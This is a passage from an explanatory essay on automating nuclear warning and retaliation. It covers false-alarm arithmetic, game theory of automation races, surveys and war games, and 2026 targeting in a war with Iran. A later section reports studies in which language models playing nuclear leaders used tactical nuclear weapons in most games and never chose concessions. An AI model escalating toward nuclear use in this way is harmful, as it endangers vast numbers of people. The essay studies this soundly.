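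Over the next two days the advisers examined the air strike more closely. George Ball of the State Department and then Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Others asked how the Soviets might respond in Berlin. Military officers could not promise that a strike would destroy every missile. Late on October 18, President Kennedy recorded that opinion had shifted during the day from a strike to a blockade. The Joint Chiefs still pressed him to attack, but on October 20 he chose the blockade. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

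If Kennedy had decided on the first morning of the Cuban missile crisis, he would probably have chosen an air strike. This is not certain, because he had not given the order and the forces needed time to prepare. The strike would have used conventional bombs, but it would have hit a Soviet force of roughly 40,000 troops, several times the American intelligence estimate. That force already had short-range nuclear weapons, which Kennedy's advisers never discovered during the crisis, so the extra days did not correct their worst error. The delay did give them a chance to notice the weaknesses of their first plan and find another.

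Waiting also had drawbacks. Work on the missile sites continued while the advisers talked. On October 27 a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had expected to bomb the responsible site if this happened, but he held back. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, American warning systems, including some at NORAD, gave false warnings during the crisis, and these remained almost unknown for years. The Air Force was also hurrying its first Minuteman missiles into silos in Montana. Its civilian head told Kennedy that launching them would take hours because of special safety arrangements, but the Archive found that crews could have launched them immediately.

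No procedure can give a president days to think once missiles are in the air. Kennedy had days because the Cuban missile crisis began with a photograph instead of a launch. But Soviet planners expected any nuclear war to follow a period of tension lasting hours or days. If they were right, leaders would make many of the important decisions before the first warning, when software that saves minutes would help little.

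### How many alarms would be real

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a good sensor will produce mostly false alarms. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst at the White House, estimated that a new warning satellite might give one false alarm a year. (An existing type of radar was much worse, and half of its initial reports were false.) Assume that the satellite detects every real attack and that one comes on average every 1,000 years. The share of alarms that are real is then

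**real attacks ÷ (real attacks + false alarms) = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.1 percent,**

or about one in 1,000. The assumed attack rate is only a guess, but a rate ten times higher would still make 99 percent of the alarms false.

A crisis changes the result much more. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given week rises to 1 percent. The satellite would give about 0.019 false alarms in that week, so the chance that an alarm was real would be 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.019), or about 34 percent. The alarm would still probably be false, but an officer could no longer dismiss it on the grounds that an attack was unlikely, which was one of the reasons Petrov gave.

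A second sensor helps because the two would rarely make a mistake at the same moment. If the radar also gives one false alarm a year, and each false alarm lasts ten minutes, the two will overlap by chance at a rate of

**2 × 1 × 1 × (10 minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year) = 0.000038 a year,**

or once in about 26,000 years. The factor of two is there because either sensor could fail first. An alarm from both sensors would then have a 96 percent chance of being real, provided that the radar also detects every attack.

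The McDonnell Douglas analysts made a similar argument in the 1970s. They called the chance of a false alarm from any one system "negligible" and the chance of correlated false alarms from two different systems "infinitesimal." The first claim was wrong by the White House's own estimate. The second depends on the sensors sharing no weakness. The next table shows what happens if a few of the satellite's false alarms have a cause, such as a shared computer fault, that also puts a false attack into the radar's reports.

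| Sensors that must agree | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alone | 1 a year | 0.1% |
| Satellite and radar, fully independent | 1 in 26,000 years | 96% |
| Satellite and radar, 1 satellite false alarm in 1,000 affects both | 1 in about 960 years | 49% |
| Satellite and radar, 1 satellite false alarm in 100 affects both | 1 in about 100 years | 9% |

A joint alarm from satellites and radars would be 90 percent trustworthy only if no more than about one satellite false alarm in 14,000 had a cause that also triggered a false radar alarm. Experience cannot show that the true figure is that low. Even if there had been no joint false alarms in 50 years, they could still happen as often as once every 17 years on average, because at that rate there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 50 years.

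The alarms of 1979 and 1980 partly support McDonnell Douglas's claim. The satellites and radars did not make the same mistake, and the errors came to light because neither had detected an attack. But the false attacks entered the system after the sensors, in the computers and messages that carried their data, which the claim did not cover. An officer who saw only NORAD's processed display in November 1979 would not have benefited from the second sensor, so the data from the two sensors must stay independent until it reaches the person who decides.

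### Would better AI change the sum?

AI could reduce false alarms, but it would have to reduce them enormously before an alarm from a single sensor was likely to be real. If it made them ten times rarer, so that the satellite gave one every ten years, 99 percent of alarms would still be false. For 90 percent of alarms to be real, the satellite could give only one false alarm every 9,000 years. Proving that rate by observation would take about 27,000 years without a false alarm. Engineers would have to rely on simulations, which would contain only the kinds of mistakes that somebody had thought of and which can themselves cause false alarms, as one did in November 1979.

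Checking one sensor against another is a more promising use of AI. AI could immediately detect that a message reports missiles no sensor has seen, as in June 1980, or that a satellite's alarm does not match its picture, as in 1983. This would help most if the program only flagged reasons to doubt an alarm and left the separate feeds visible. If it also interpreted both sensors, its errors would move the system down the table.

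People's trust in a warning system matters as much as its error rate. Podvig warned in 2006 that the reliable American system might be more likely than the unreliable Russian one to cause a mistaken launch, because American operators might not question a convincing alarm. If an old system gives one false alarm a year and leaders believe one in 10,000 of them, they would be fooled once in 10,000 years on average. If a better system gives one false alarm every ten years but leaders believe one in 100, they would be fooled once in 1,000 years, which is ten times as often.

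In June 1980, SAC's officers could call NORAD to ask whether it had detected anything. The Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces account considers what would happen if the screen had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI instead of a row of odd numbers. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the program had reached its assessment. Extra time would then help only if the officers could use it to examine the sensor data themselves.

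## Would a faster or automated adversary force others to automate?

A government that wants people to check every warning might still feel forced to give the job to software once a rival had done so. Lowther wrote in 2019 that the United States might have to automate if Russia and China did. The argument is persuasive partly because it is already true of some military tasks. Whether it is true of nuclear retaliation depends on what a country would lose by responding later.

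### Defenses that have to be fast

A warship's radar cannot see over the horizon. If its antenna is 20 meters above the water and an incoming missile is skimming the waves at 5 meters, the radar can first detect the missile at about

**4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 kilometers.**

A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one flying three times as fast needs 31 seconds. In that time the crew has to identify the missile and fire an interceptor, ideally early enough to fire again if the first one misses. Many ships therefore carry a last-ditch gun, such as the American Phalanx, that can find and shoot at missiles by itself once the crew has set it to automatic. A faster enemy missile does force the defender to act faster here, because the ship has to stop the missile before it hits. Patriot batteries have the same problem with ballistic missiles. Malicious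 software can spread through a network within seconds, so security programs block suspicious files without waiting for human approval.

These systems have made serious mistakes. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the American frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips meant to confuse enemy radar and hit the battleship Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, and both crew members ejected safely. In 2003, ten days after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, another shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

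People also make mistakes when they have little time. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Navy investigators found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending. This supports Lowther's complaint that critics hold AI to a standard they don't apply to people.

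Retaliation is less urgent than interception, because an interceptor is useless if it launches a minute too late, while a submarine can retaliate the next day. Engineers can also test interceptors against real targets many times, and a false alarm that launches one usually wastes ammunition instead of starting a war.

Stock trading shows what can happen when competitors do have to match one another's speed. Trading firms automated because the first order to arrive gets the price. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, which, as Schwartz and Horowitz note, wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. Unlike a nuclear strike, the crash could be reversed, and the market recovered. Regulators responded by requiring exchanges to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too far too quickly, which gave people time to assess the move.

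### The race as a game

A simple game shows when a rival's automation should change a country's own choice. Two rivals each decide whether to automate retaliation or wait for a person to order it, and each wants the lowest possible chance of suffering a nuclear attack in a given year. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates:

- Each automated system has a 0.5 percent chance per year of launching by mistake. The victim retaliates, so a mistake by either system means an attack on both countries.
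- A country with survivable forces has a 0.1 percent chance of suffering a deliberate attack, however quickly it would respond.
- A country with vulnerable forces also has a 0.1 percent chance if it automates. If it waits, the chance is 0.3 percent when the rival waits too. It is 2 percent when the rival has automated, assuming this lets the rival strike before a person could respond.

Adding the chances gives the first country's total risk. The rival faces the same table.

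| First country's choice | Survivable forces, rival waits | Survivable forces, rival automates | Vulnerable forces, rival waits | Vulnerable forces, rival automates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Automate | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

A state with survivable forces is safer waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival automates, the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, but automating in response would only add a second machine that could make a mistake.

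Lowther's argument holds when forces are vulnerable. If both sides wait, neither gains by automating alone. If one automates, the other can reduce its risk from 2.5 to 1.1 percent by automating too. Both then have a risk of 1.1 percent, more than three times what it was when both waited.

The general rule is to automate only if

**chance of deliberate attack if you wait − chance if you automate > chance that your own system launches by mistake.**

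The rival's mistakes don't appear in the rule because they add the same risk whatever the country chooses. A rival's unreliable launch system is worrying, but it doesn't justify building one too, because the threat of retaliation cannot deter a computer error.

Moderately reliable software could start a race to automate that bad software would not. Suppose the chance of a mistaken launch fell to 0.15 percent. A country with vulnerable forces could then reduce its risk slightly, from 0.3 to 0.25 percent, by automating even if its rival waited. The rival would reason the same way, and both would end up with a risk of 0.4 percent, higher than if both had waited. Both automating would be safer than both waiting only if the chance of a mistaken launch fell below 0.1 percent.

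The most important assumption is that automation lets the rival attack faster. Automated retaliation doesn't do this, since a missile takes half an hour to arrive whether a person or a program ordered its launch. Perimeter did not reduce the time an American president had to decide. A more plausible danger is software that finds missile trucks and submarines quickly enough for a first strike to destroy them. Bracken expects AI to spread to nuclear forces, but thinks no technological advantage will last long, because rivals will copy it or find a counter.

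A country with vulnerable forces can also try to make them survivable. Against an automated rival, this would reduce its risk to 0.6 percent, compared with 1.1 percent if it automated. The best argument for automation is that new submarines or mobile launchers take years to build, while software might be ready sooner.

More missiles can also help. Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* gives an example in which a country needs 100 missiles left after a first strike, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker must fire 200 missiles if the country starts with 200, 800 if it starts with 400, and 2,400 if it starts with 800. Two countries with 400 missiles each would therefore have less to fear from each other than two countries with 200 each. But this works only if each missile carries one warhead. An attacker with four warheads on each of its 400 missiles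 would have 1,600 warheads, twice as many as it needed.

### Fear of what the rival fears

Governments usually don't know exactly what their rivals have automated. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how this kind of uncertainty can compound. Schelling imagined a homeowner who comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling wanted to know whether this "multiplier" effect could trap two rational people.

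The game above has a similar trap. Suppose a country with vulnerable forces thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival has secretly automated. Its risk in percent is 0.3 + 2.2*q* if it waits and 0.6 + 0.5*q* if it automates. The two are equal when

*q* = 0.3 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 18 percent.

If the country thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a secret system, it should wait, but if a rumor raises its estimate to 20 percent, it should automate. The rival can do the same calculation. If it expects the rumor to make the first country automate, it has reason to automate too, even if the rumor is false. Existing claims could already feed such rumors, including the unconfirmed report that AI software is the central component of Perimeter.

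A country with survivable forces can ignore the rumor, because for it waiting is safer at every value of *q*. Automation is also reversible, unlike a shot in Schelling's gunfight. A government can switch off an automated system, and a rival that suspects one exists has time to ask questions or gather intelligence. Inspection would be difficult, though. Schwartz and Horowitz think governments would almost certainly refuse to share the source code, for fear that an enemy would find a weakness in it.

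### Throwing away the steering wheel

A country might also automate to make its threats more believable. An adversary may not believe a leader who threatens nuclear war over a small piece of territory, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Schelling proposed creating a risk that the leader does not fully control. He compared this to two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one who moves closer to the edge makes an accident more likely, so the other may give in.

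Herman Kahn described a more drastic tactic for the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Kahn pointed out that this fails if the other driver isn't looking, or has done the same thing.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn imagined a "Doomsday Machine," a computer that would destroy all human life if enough bombs exploded on the United States. He thought it would be a frightening and convincing deterrent, but he rejected it because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and do so automatically.

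The game of chicken leads to a different conclusion from the game about vulnerable forces. Once the other driver has thrown away the steering wheel, the worst reply is to throw away your own. Whoever commits first has the advantage, so a country that fears its rival will automate has a reason to do so first, but no reason to copy the rival afterwards. Even the first to commit may misjudge the risk. An article in War on the Rocks argues that faster decisions, vulnerable networks and disinformation now leave more to chance in crises, and a leader who wanted a small, useful risk of war might create a much larger one.

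Commitment adds most to threats that nobody expects a person to carry out, such as starting a nuclear war to protect a conquest. It adds less to a threat to retaliate for a massive nuclear attack, which the survivors might well carry out.

### An automated threat tested on voters and MPs

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read a version in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but does not mention nuclear weapons.

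In the second version, Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO crosses that line. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read either that Putin would make the final decision or that AI would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. Because the assignment was random, any difference in the groups' answers probably comes from the text they read.

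The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the public. People who read about the automated system thought Russian nuclear use was an average of 12.3 percentage points more likely than those who read about the human-controlled threat did, and they thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely. About 20 percent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

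In the second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, the researchers made the test harder by removing the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz put the effect on the public's belief in the threat at over 13 points.

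In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament. Each MP read both kinds of nuclear threat, in random order, with these average results:

| MPs' answers | Ambiguous warning | Nuclear threat, not automated | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
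| Chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs did not find the automated threat clearly more believable than the human one; the difference of about half a point could easily be chance. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, which is roughly ten or eleven people in a sample of 117.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, and may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that pointing to a machine would make backing down easier to justify to voters. If the second explanation is right, automation gives politicians an excuse to back down but doesn't frighten them more than an ordinary threat does.

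For both the public and MPs, much of the effect came from making the nuclear threat explicit, which a leader could do without automating anything. In the first survey, the share of people who thought nuclear use was more likely than not rose from 35 percent after the ambiguous warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind.

The surveys also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in a real crisis, because participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemies of this, and they would know it had a reason to bluff. Participants also could not consult allies or change their minds over days of debate. Most of the MPs surveyed would not be among the ministers deciding how to respond in a real crisis.

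The scenario was also about using nuclear threats to protect an invasion. The surveys did not test whether automated retaliation would deter a nuclear attack better than a submarine fleet under human command, or whether Britain would want to automate in response. They are therefore decent evidence that automation could help a country intimidate others, but little evidence about whether those others would have to automate too. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest threatening sanctions against any country that builds such a system.

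### War games with human players

A 2020 RAND war game tested machine-speed conflict with people making the main decisions. According to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with the researcher Yuna Wong, China was the dominant power in its region in the scenario, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had autonomous weapons.

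The fighting escalated until people died, although the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. Wong recalled that after the first deaths it was "a different game." The machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage. Players also signaled their determination by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

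This result supports worries about letting two automated forces react to each other. But it comes from one exploratory game about conventional war, and the same players did not play a comparison game with slower weapons.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a later study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports on two crisis games held in 2023. The 29 players, all national security professionals, represented a country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The study compared a randomly chosen group that knew how much AI the rival used with a group that did not. The rival's moves followed a script that became steadily more aggressive.

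Knowing about the rival's AI made no observable difference to the players' strategies. More than 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, in their first response. The group without this information made more diplomatic approaches to find out what the rival's software could do.

This counts against the idea that leaders would automatically copy a more automated rival. But with only about 15 people in each group, the researchers could expect to detect only a very large difference, perhaps 50 percentage points in the share choosing a given response. The rival in the game also used AI throughout its military and intelligence services, which is far less alarming than automated nuclear launch.

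### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating to a more extreme action, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was an accident.

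At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. After one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

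GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its games. This suggests that a model may behave differently when told that time is running out, even if a few minutes is ample time for a computer to think. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

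The opponent mattered as well. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened strategic nuclear attack, and their game ended after 16 turns. Testing one country's system alone would therefore not show how it would behave against another's.

The rules of Payne's game may explain some of the aggression. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that refused to escalate would therefore tend to lose, and no model faced the millions of deaths that give a real leader reason to hold back. Newer models have also replaced all three that played the game.

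Panda and Reddie (2026) observe in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that experiments like this have produced alarming headlines. Other simulations have been less dramatic. In the one described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the games commonly ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found that models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons when answering single questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened nuclear use in 8 to 22 percent of answers, but no model chose to use nuclear weapons more than 1.9 percent of the time.

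Some of the gap with Payne's results comes from the number of chances each model had. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had carried a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, it would have occurred in

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 45 percent of games.

That is still less than half the rate Payne found. The rules of the game, the presence of an opponent and the choice of models probably explain much of the remaining difference.

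The inconsistency of the answers is a bigger problem for anyone who wants software to order a launch. Jensen and colleagues asked each model the same question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. They ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness, which a launch system could reduce. But the answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Across all models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea were a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy.

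Language can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a conflict and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Two countries could therefore use the same model and get different advice about the same crisis.

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models decide whether to launch. A dedicated system with fixed rules would at least respond consistently. These studies are more relevant to software that advises leaders, and they suggest that a government should be wary of copying a rival's system just because the rival seems to trust it.

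### Faster targeting in the Iran war

The war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026 gives some evidence about speed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single team checking every target would have had about 86 seconds for each, while 50 teams working in parallel would have had about 72 minutes. How carefully the military could check its targets therefore depended on how many people it assigned as well as on the software.

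One strike hit the school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir disputes that its software was at fault and says there is no evidence that it was. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

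If the press reports are right, a person could have caught the mistake by checking newer information. A school does not move, so the Americans could probably have spent another hour checking without losing much. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Iran was using automated weapons that forced the Americans to hurry. They seem to have worked at that speed because they could, and because hitting many targets early gives an attacker an advantage.

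Schwartz and Horowitz warn that fast conventional war could tempt a country to automate its nuclear forces by making it fear that it would lose its leaders before they could respond. A small nuclear power might have this fear if its enemy could hit 1,000 targets in a day. The stronger country could create the fear without automating any of its own nuclear forces, and promising to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons would do little to relieve it.
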